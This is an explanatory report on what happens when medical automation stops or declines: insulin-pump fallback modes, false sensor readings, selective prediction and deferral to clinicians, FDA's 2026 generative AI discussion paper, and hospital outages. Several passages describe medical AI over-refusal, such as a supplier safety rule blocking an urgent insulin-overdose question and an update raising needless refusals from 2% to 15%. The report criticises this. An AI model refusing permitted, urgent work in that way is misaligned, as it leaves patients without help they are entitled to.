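On older Omnipod 5 Pods, a safety alarm also forced users out of automatic mode. When the system had paused insulin or delivered the maximum for too long, users had to check their glucose with a fingerstick, switch to manual mode and stay there for at least five minutes. On newer Pods, users check their glucose and tap "OK" to continue in automatic mode. FDA cleared this change in December 2025.

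The new alarm should mean that fewer people forget to turn automation back on. However, users can tap "OK" without checking their glucose, and the old procedure at least made the alarm harder to dismiss without thinking. Innolitics' *FDA 510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025) summarises evidence from simulation and software testing, but no tests with users.

### What an hour without automation costs

The trials allow a rough estimate of what people lose when automation stops. The Omnipod 5 trial compared three months on the system with two weeks of each person's usual treatment. The last column below converts the difference in time spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL into minutes per hour.

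| Group and period | Usual treatment | Omnipod 5 | Difference per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, whole day | 52.5% | 68.0% | 9 minutes |
| Children, midnight to 6 am | 55.3% | 78.1% | 14 minutes |
| Ages 14 to 70, whole day | 64.7% | 73.9% | 6 minutes |
| Ages 14 to 70, midnight to 6 am | 64.3% | 78.1% | 8 minutes |

Most people therefore lose only a few minutes in the target glucose range when automation stops for an occasional hour. They lose much more when it stops for a whole night, especially children, who would lose about 80 minutes in range between midnight and 6 am. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from training and attention.

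Control-IQ's main trial is a better comparison because it was randomised. Over six months, 112 people used the system and 56 used a sensor and a pump without automation. Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2019) gives time in range as 71% with the system and 59% without it, a difference of about seven minutes an hour. This is close to what someone would lose by switching to manual mode with a working sensor.

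Losing the sensor is probably worse than either comparison suggests. People in the control group could see their glucose and respond to it, but a user whose sensor has failed needs fingersticks to do the same, and won't check or respond while asleep. The average loss of time in range is a poor measure of danger, because a few hours of moderately high glucose can reduce time in range as much as a severe low does.

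### When the reading is wrong but believable

Every fallback described so far starts when readings stop, so a false reading that arrives on time keeps the system in automatic mode. Insulet warns that falsely high readings can lead to too much insulin, seizures and death, and that falsely low ones can stop insulin long enough to cause ketoacidosis or death.

A sensor that always reads too high by the same amount is especially hard to detect. If the controller brings the reading to its target, true glucose is below the target by the amount of the sensor's error. With a target of 110 mg/dL and a sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too high, the screen shows 110 while the person's glucose is 50. A more effective controller would reach this dangerous level more reliably, and low-glucose alarms that use the same sensor would not sound.

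Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, can cause this kind of error by raising the readings of Dexcom sensors. The 2022 summary for Omnipod 5 says people who take it should not use the algorithm, because the false readings could lead to severe hypoglycaemia. The 2026 summary for Control-IQ+ warns against using Dexcom readings for treatment decisions while taking the drug. Both warnings work only if the prescriber and the patient know about the interaction, because the pump cannot detect it.

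The alarm that sounds when insulin has no effect catches some false readings. If a sensor is stuck at 250 mg/dL, the pump will deliver its maximum, the reading won't fall, and Omnipod 5 will eventually alert the user to check. A sensor stuck at a low value will lead to a long pause in insulin delivery and an alarm. But a reading that is always 60 mg/dL too high still rises and falls with true glucose, so the response to insulin looks normal. The federal requirement to handle data outside specified limits doesn't help either, because a true glucose of 50 would read as 110, which is well within those limits.

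A fingerstick test is the obvious check, and Insulet tells users to do one whenever their symptoms don't match the sensor. This protects small children and sleeping users less well. It also doesn't help if the user switches to manual mode but keeps trusting the sensor. Omnipod 5's bolus calculator can still use sensor readings in manual mode, so the same false reading may be used to calculate the next dose. Control-IQ stops filling in the sensor reading automatically when automation is off. That is less convenient after an ordinary switch to manual mode, but safer if the user switched because the sensor was wrong.

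### When insulin doesn't reach the body

In each of the two main trials, one user of the automated system developed diabetic ketoacidosis, probably because of a failed infusion. This can happen even when the glucose signal and algorithm are working. If the tube under the skin has come out or become blocked, switching from an automatic rate to a preset one doesn't help because the insulin still doesn't reach the body. Omnipod 5's high-glucose alarm therefore includes instructions to check the Pod for leaks and test for ketones, which the body produces when it lacks insulin. Users may have to replace the Pod before any mode can work.

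These trials were too small to measure how often such emergencies happen. The Omnipod 5 trial covered about 60 person-years of use and recorded three cases of severe hypoglycaemia, none attributed to automatic delivery or a malfunction. Zero attributed cases in that time is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 5 per 100 person-years, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the time observed. FDA acknowledged that the trial could not reliably compare rates of severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, and said it would order a safety study after the product went on sale. It had also ordered one for Control-IQ, whose users had reported more high glucose and ketosis than the control group, possibly because the two groups reported events differently.

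## When should a medical AI decline to answer, and what should follow?

A medical AI should decline when someone else is likely to handle the case better and can do so in time. When automatic control stops, insulin systems and stimulators can usually keep delivering insulin or stimulation at a fixed level. But when a chatbot or decision-support tool declines, a person still has an unanswered question, and the result depends on who answers it next.

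### Low confidence, scope and safety rules

An app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin could decline to answer for different reasons. One user's glucose readings contradict each other, and the model abstains because its confidence is too low. Another user asks about a rash, and the app refuses because it wasn't built to assess rashes. A third user, who may have injected twice by mistake, asks how much insulin is dangerous. The general-purpose language model inside the app refuses because its supplier has a safety rule against answering questions that might come from someone planning self-harm.

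Each user needs a different response, so if the app shows all three the same "I can't help with that", none of them will know what to do. A fingerstick test might resolve the contradictory readings, but more data won't help an insulin app assess a rash. The refusal over the dangerous dose is the hardest for the manufacturer to fix, because the supplier wrote the rule for the general public, not for people with an insulin prescription. It is also an over-refusal, which is risky if the user needs advice within minutes.

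### What abstention does to the number of errors

In selective prediction, a model gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. Let *c*(*x*) be the model's confidence in case *x*, and *t* the threshold. Two figures then describe the model's performance:

- Coverage is the share of all cases with *c*(*x*) ≥ *t*, which are the ones the model answers.
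- Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Raising the threshold reduces coverage. It also reduces selective error, provided the model is less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 cases (all numbers here are invented). With a threshold, it abstains on 200 cases, including 60 that it would have gotten wrong. Coverage, the share of cases it answers, is now 80%, and selective error, the error rate on those cases, falls from 10% to 40/800, or 5%. But clinicians, who also make mistakes, have to decide the other 200 cases.

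| | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers every case | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Clinicians err on 15% of deferred cases | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Clinicians err on 35% of deferred cases | 40 | 70 | 110 |

If clinicians err on 35% of the deferred cases, abstention is worse than letting the model answer everything. The break-even rate is 30% (60 of 200), which is the model's error rate on those same cases. Selective error, the model's error rate on the cases it answers, is 5% however well clinicians do, so a manufacturer who reports only that figure hasn't shown that abstention helps patients.

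The 200 deferred cases are likely to be hard for people as well. A clinician who errs on 10% of all patients could do much worse on these and might not beat the 30% error rate.

Deferring more cases doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Suppose the manufacturer raises the threshold and the model defers another 100 cases, of which it would have got 8 wrong. If clinicians get 15 of them wrong, total errors rise from 70 to 77. The best threshold is the one at which the model and the clinicians would be equally likely to get the next case to be deferred wrong.

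The benefit of declining also depends on how well the confidence scores predict errors. If the model had chosen the 200 cases to decline at random, it would have been wrong on about 20 of them, and clinicians would have needed an error rate below 10% on those cases to do better.

### Learning to defer

Unlike a confidence threshold, learning to defer takes the clinician into account. Developers train a rule on cases for which they have the model's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer. The rule then sends each new case to the model or the clinician, whichever is more likely to be right.

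The two methods can make opposite choices. Suppose that on 100 unusual cases the model makes 30 errors and clinicians make 40, while on 100 ordinary cases the model makes 10 and clinicians make 4. A confidence threshold sends the unusual cases to clinicians and leaves the ordinary ones to the model, for a total of 50 errors. That is worse than using the model alone (40) or clinicians alone (44). A learned rule would do the reverse and make 34 errors.

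Learning to defer is limited by the quality of the record of clinicians' decisions used to train the rule. A rule trained on specialists at a teaching hospital may send the wrong cases to a general practitioner, or to the same specialists at the end of a night shift. Developers also need to know the true diagnosis, which may take months to emerge.

### Calibration and over-refusal

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. If a model is consistently overconfident, a higher confidence threshold for answering will compensate, but no threshold will help if wrong answers get the same scores as right ones.

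Calibration can also fail when a model is used on new patients. For the skin-image algorithm described earlier, a threshold chosen on the familiar benchmark would probably have let through far more errors in clinical practice than its developers expected.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In the simulated case of the girl with the leaking infusion site, an abstention rule based on the model's confidence would have helped only if the model had assigned low confidence to its explanations for her high glucose.

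Measuring refusal requires one set of test questions that the system should answer and another that it should decline. The over-refusal rate is the share of the first set that it refuses. This rate must be reported alongside the share of the second set that it answers, because a system that refused every question would score perfectly on the second measure but be useless.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

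In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper that treats several of these failures as things to test for before a device goes on sale. It covers devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content).

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and as proposing no change of policy. The paper doesn't address whether FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses, and it adds nothing to manufacturers' binding duties. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA intends to use the feedback to inform future guidance. That guidance could take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA issued a similar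 paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's paper in detail. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and had lobbied for some of the paper's ideas, so its description is more useful than its favorable opinion. The FDA's paper ranks the risk of each software function on two axes.

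**Activity** is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without telling anyone what to do, such as a heart disease risk score. At the next level, it directs someone to act, such as by telling a patient to seek emergency care. Above that, the software takes action itself, first under a clinician's supervision and then, at the highest level, with full autonomy.

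**Consequences** are the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, as does advising someone on adjusting background insulin, although the software only provides information in both cases. When software acts without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

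A manufacturer can't lower a product's risk level by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. FDA is also considering whether functions for patients are riskier than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge the output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that long conversations may start with general information and become more directive. An app that checks only whether the first message is in scope would miss this change.

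The axes fit wrong answers better than missing ones. Nobody relies on an incorrect output when a system needlessly refuses, but the patient may still come to harm. FDA's proposed tests deal with this more directly. They would cover up to ten elements, chosen according to the device's purpose and risk, and four of them concern declining or handing over:

| Element | What FDA would want to test |
|---|---|
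| Recognition and escalation (S.1) | How long the system takes to escalate as a conversation reveals danger, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether it escalates too little or too much |
| Scope (S.2) | Whether it stays within its purpose under manipulation, emotional pressure and long conversations, with over-refusal also counted as a failure |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral (S.3) | Whether it defers appropriately, with false confidence about contested or outdated information counted as a safety failure |
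| Agentic skills (A.1) | For software that carries out several steps itself, whether it recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before irreversible actions |

Counting errors in both directions is the best feature of this scheme. If it counted only missed escalations, a manufacturer could get a perfect score by sending everyone to hospital.

It leaves open how to weigh missed emergencies against needless hospital visits. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 10 of them have an emergency. One version misses 1 emergency and sends 50 other people to hospital needlessly. A second misses 2 and sends only 10 needlessly. The first is better if a missed emergency is more than 40 times as bad as a needless visit. A missed heart attack seems that bad, but the ratio would be different for a sprained ankle.

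The discussion paper gives no such ratio. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises it for not discussing how manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria, and thinks this question should arguably have come first. Covington also notes that FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny each part of the risk grid would bring.

FDA would test the finished product as patients will use it, rather than the foundation model alone. This matters for refusals because a product's instructions and filters can block questions that the foundation model would have answered. The testing would also include repeated runs and paraphrased questions, which could reveal that a system answers "Can I take these two drugs together?" but refuses when someone names the drugs in a different order.

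After these tests, the manufacturer would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the system runs during normal care but staff don't see its outputs. This seems especially suitable for studying deferral because clinicians decide every case themselves, so the manufacturer can measure how often they err on the cases the model would have deferred. The result of the earlier example depended on whether this error rate was 15% or 35%.

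FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a model. Lenz sympathises with the aim but says that FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to do this. Monitoring may also be a poor way to find harmful refusals, because a wrong dose leaves a record and perhaps a complaint, whereas a patient who gets no answer may just close the app. To find these cases, the manufacturer would have to contact a sample of the people it turned away.

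### What the comments asked for

*GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments on the paper. Businesses and healthcare providers disagreed mainly about who should carry the burden.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide on safety measures and evidence, but doesn't want a device's position on the grid to automatically determine its approval route. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, because two manufacturers might otherwise place similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products to fit the categories rather than to address the risk.

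The Chamber objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that collects questions for the next appointment is clearly less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today, but that difference comes from what the tools do. When two tools both recommend a dose, the one used by patients has less protection, because a nurse is more likely than a patient to notice an absurd dose.

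Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients and still support innovation.

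The providers' argument is persuasive for the model's error and refusal rates, which a small clinic cannot measure. It is weaker for what happens after the model defers, because only the clinic knows whether anyone is on duty to take the case. Someone has to be responsible for both the model's error and refusal rates and the handling of the cases it defers.

Stakeholders were similarly divided in earlier consultations. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the industry group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated approval routes. Healthcare Dive reported that when FDA asked separately about monitoring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted FDA to keep using its existing frameworks.

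### UpDoc, a cleared product that locks

UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, is already on the US market and has a form of refusal built in. FDA cleared it in December 2025 under the number K253281 (FDA, 2025). In June 2026, its maker announced that FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026).

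FDA's public documents on K253281 don't mention a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service", which patients can talk or type to, and a separate "Clinical Service". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* assumes that UpDoc's announcement refers to this clearance. It concludes from the FDA record and UpDoc's patents that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the dose. This is plausible, but a patent describes what a company might build, which may differ from the product it sells.

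The FDA record does support the part about the protocol. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires pre-approved changes to keep the dosing logic deterministic, which means that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The system works like this:

1. A healthcare provider sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose.
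2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by voice, chat or keypad.
3. Software in the cloud calculates the next dose from the provider's plan. By default, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time, so someone on 20 units would get between 16 and 24.
4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the system may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention.
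5. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the system always locks and gives the same advice.

The last step is an out-of-scope refusal that doesn't depend on a model's confidence. Anyone can check the rule by comparing the symptom with the plan. The drawback is that a harmless symptom the provider left out of the plan would also lock the system. For a drug that can cause dangerous lows, refusing too often is probably better than refusing too rarely.

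However, the rule works only if the conversation software records the patient's words correctly. If a patient mentions feeling shaky and the software doesn't record it, the system won't lock. If the software records a glucose reading of 115 as 150, the protocol will calculate the dose from the wrong number. UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing for the application. FDA's summaries give no figures for recording errors or needless locks.

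They also don't explain who unlocks the system, how soon the provider learns of the lockout, or what dose the patient should take in the meantime. If the app locks at bedtime, the patient still has to decide what to do about that night's injection.

### When the supplier changes the model

A manufacturer that builds on another company's foundation model doesn't fully control when its product refuses. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusal behaviour, content policies and version control among the things a supplier's model may affect. UpDoc may be one such manufacturer. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, trade reports in January 2024 described its platform as using several outside models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google. That was nearly two years before the FDA cleared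 the product, so it may use different models now.

An update can make a model safer for the public but less useful in a clinic. Suppose a manufacturer tests its product on 100 questions it should decline and 200 it should answer. After the update, the product declines 99 of the 100, up from 90, so the supplier could fairly report that correct refusals have risen from 90% to 99%. But the product also refuses 30 of the 200 legitimate questions, up from 4, so needless refusals for patients have risen from 2% to 15%.

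**A restriction** can have the same effect without changing the model. For instance, if the supplier adds a filter that blocks questions about overdoses, a medication app might no longer be able to help with one of the most urgent questions it receives.

**Withdrawal** is easier to notice, because the product stops getting answers when the supplier shuts the model down. A contract can require the supplier to give notice, and the manufacturer can tie its product to one version of the model, but that version works only while the supplier keeps it running.

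In its discussion paper, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the possible controls range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Some changes might fit into a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make specified modifications without a new application. UpDoc has such a plan, but the decision summary refers to six categories of change and lists only five, such as adding newly approved insulins or new ways to enter existing data. None of the five explicitly covers replacing a language model. For any change outside the plan, UpDoc must decide whether the change needs a new application. That procedure assumes the company controls the timing, but a supplier might change the model before UpDoc has made that decision.

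Innolitics suggests rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. The set must be large enough to separate a real change from chance. Suppose a product normally refuses 2% of legitimate questions and an update raises this to 5%. With 100 questions a night, average refusals rise from 2 to 5. An alarm that goes off at 5 refusals would do so by chance about one night in 20 before the update, and would miss the change on more than two nights in five after it. With 2,000 questions, the averages are 40 and 100, and the change would be obvious the next morning.

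FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would confidentially give FDA information about its model, including any commitment to announce updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission, but would still have to show that their own devices were safe. FDA acknowledges that suppliers may have little reason to take part, since medical products are a small part of the market for a general-purpose model.

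A product can best keep working without its model if its essential function never depended on it. UpDoc's patients can enter their data by keypad, and its dosing rule is deterministic, so in principle the app could keep adjusting insulin without any conversation. FDA's summaries don't say whether the company has planned for this. The calculation also runs in the cloud, so an outage at UpDoc or its hosting company could still stop it. d-Nav, the older insulin calculator that FDA compared UpDoc to, could recommend the next dose on the patient's phone. Hospital systems also have outages, during which even a working model may be inaccessible.

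### What a usable refusal contains

A usable refusal gives a reason, a route to a person and a default for urgent cases.

When a medical AI declines to answer, the reason it gives should tell the user what to do differently. "Your last two readings disagree, so please do a fingerstick test" is much more useful than "I can't help with that". If a safety rule blocked the question, the app should make that clear. Otherwise, the user may conclude that no answer exists or that the question wasn't important.

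When the app declines to answer, it has to direct the user to someone who is available. "Contact your healthcare provider" is of little use at 3 am if the clinic opens at nine. The app should give a number that someone will answer at that hour, along with the likely wait, and pass on what the user has already reported so that the nurse doesn't have to start again. The manufacturer can build this link, but the clinic has to staff it. If the nurse already has more deferred cases than she can handle, the user will still face a delay.

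The default covers the time before anyone answers. Clinicians should write it, and the app should store it as fixed text outside the language model, so that it still appears when the model refuses or the supplier has switched the model off. For the user who may have injected insulin twice, the screen could show instructions to check glucose now, keep something sugary within reach and call the on-call nurse, and to call an ambulance if the user feels faint or nobody picks up.

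## Can clinicians and patients take over when the automation stops?

Clinicians can usually take over from a failed AI tool, but they may start late or work less well than they did before they had it. Patients at home are harder to rely on, because they may be asleep or too ill to act. FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices names four hazards that can make it harder to take over: automation bias, complacency, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation. Complacent users monitor the technology less often because it seems reliable. Users who lose situational awareness know less about the patient or the device because automation handles the decisions. Users' skills can also degrade when automation always does the task.

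Most of the evidence is about doctors who read images or make diagnoses with AI advice, so it applies less directly to a nurse or patient who has to take over a pump.

### Complacency

A complacent user may not notice that a device has failed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two early experiments which suggest that people search less carefully when they think a machine is searching too. In the first, doctors performing colonoscopies, which inspect the bowel with a camera, moved their eyes less when an AI tool was marking possible polyps on the live video. In the second, doctors' detection in mammography got worse when they expected AI support.

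Alerts can also lose their effect over a working day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With the AI tool on, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without the tool, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Ordinary tiredness should have lowered the rate with or without the tool, so alert fatigue is a plausible explanation. But a box around a polyp is a much gentler alert than a bedside alarm, and a manufacturer can't use these figures to predict how fast a nurse will respond to a failing pump.

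### Automation bias

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
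|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experimenters made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of a real AI model in which pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. This rate is low more because the model was rarely wrong than because pathologists caught its errors, and it would rise if the model got worse. The model was wrong in 120 of the readings, and in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without it. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the pathologist had a correct diagnosis to lose, and pathologists adopted the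 model's error in at least 30% of them.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

People also make mistakes without AI, so a fair test needs a comparison group. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 simulated consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall,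 the assistant raised the share of cases in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included a correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%, so switching it off would also mean fewer correct diagnoses. The company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

### Loss of situational awareness

A clinician who takes over has to know the patient's condition and what the device was doing. Studies of image reading can't test this well, because the doctor can still see the whole image. The problem is more serious with a closed-loop device, which can mask a patient's decline by keeping a reading steady.

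Clinicians can also misinterpret a missing prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested how clinicians treated acute respiratory failure with an inaccurate AI model. Without AI, they chose the right treatment 62% of the time. The model's advice made them significantly less accurate. When the system withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong, accuracy partly recovered, to 55%, but clinicians were then more likely to undertreat patients who needed intervention. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, although the results alone can't establish this. The effect appeared only in clinicians who had not used AI before, so it may be one of the easier problems to fix with training.

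### Skill degradation and the colonoscopy study

In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced an AI polyp-marking tool for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. This let Budzyń and colleagues observe doctors who had got used to the tool working without it. They compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

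The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which barely changed the result, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

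The pattern of the decline is also odd for a general loss of skill. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors. It fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance if those early rates were unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). In their published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

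A later prospective trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
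| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so their result is uncertain too.

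The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. That is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that retires a tool for good, but less so for an outage, when doctors who were recently using the tool have to work without it, as the Polish doctors did.

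A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched patients, half of whom had AI-assisted colonoscopies. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at it from the start improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that its team included developers of the tool. Doctors may also have improved for reasons unrelated to AI. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, the rate of invasive cancer found was more than twice as high in the group without AI. It attributes this to the tool distracting doctors with trivial polyps. If so, a doctor who loses the tool may not always be worse off.

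AI use seems unlikely to cause a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. A temporary loss among doctors who use AI every day is plausible but unproven. Neither conclusion applies easily to a doctor who adjusts a drug infusion by hand perhaps once a year.

### What happened during hospital outages

Planners usually assume that when a clinician takes over from an AI tool, everything else still works. A hospital-wide outage may remove both the tool and the records, scans and laboratory results that the clinician would use instead. The best-documented outages didn't start with AI, but they show what taking over is like under those conditions.

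On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike made Windows computers crash and restart, and staff had to repair each affected machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). They classed 239 of the 1,098 services that went down as directly relevant to patient care, including access to patient records, medical images and fetal monitoring. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, and about 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

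These figures are estimates made from outside the hospitals. A service can stop responding to the internet while staff inside still use it, and Tully and colleagues couldn't identify the purpose of many services. They also didn't measure harm to patients, but the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) confirms that some hospitals delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Fortune (2024) quotes a doctor who found every computer down and couldn't view records, check the drug monitoring programme or send prescriptions. His team wrote everything on paper, which slowed the whole clinic.

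Ransomware, which locks a hospital's systems until someone pays, causes much longer interruptions. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that have to use downtime procedures after a cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average. A plan to use paper records that works for an afternoon may not work for three weeks.

Ransomware attacks also provide the clearest evidence of harm. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose 34–38%. An earlier version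 of the study, reported by SecureWorld (2024), put the increase at about one extra death per 100 Medicare inpatients, or 42 to 67 deaths between 2016 and 2021.

The study design is fairly strong. Neprash and colleagues compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, which were probably similar kinds of target. Because the patients were already in hospital when the attack began, sicker people arriving during it can't explain the deaths. The result doesn't show what losing a single AI tool would do, since these hospitals lost far more.

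The damage also spreads to hospitals whose own systems are working. Dameff, Tully and colleagues studied two emergency departments near a hospital group that was under attack for a month (*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, 2023). Visits to the two departments rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times increased, and more people left without seeing a doctor. Sending patients elsewhere is therefore a limited fallback, especially if the same supplier's failure has also affected the neighbouring hospitals.

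*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 316 harms found in a review of 59 studies and a search of Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. They include fetal deaths after monitoring connections failed. The catalogue can't show how common each harm is, and 184 of the entries came from Reddit posts. It is more useful for identifying who is at risk, namely patients with emergencies such as a stroke or cardiac arrest, where minutes matter, and patients with conditions such as cancer or diabetes who depend on digital services and can deteriorate quickly without them.

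### Downtime procedures

A downtime procedure is a hospital's written plan for working without its computers. Many hospitals keep a read-only copy of their records, which shows each patient's allergies, drugs and results up to the moment of the failure. Staff can't add to it, so they write new orders and notes on paper. The copy is useful only if it still works after the fault, and a copy that runs on the same network as the main system may fail too.

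An AI tool that is running but may be wrong presents a different problem, because it keeps giving advice until someone switches it off. Someone with the authority to pause it has to make that decision, as happened when the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. The plan should name a person on duty who can pause the tool at night without waiting for a committee or the supplier.

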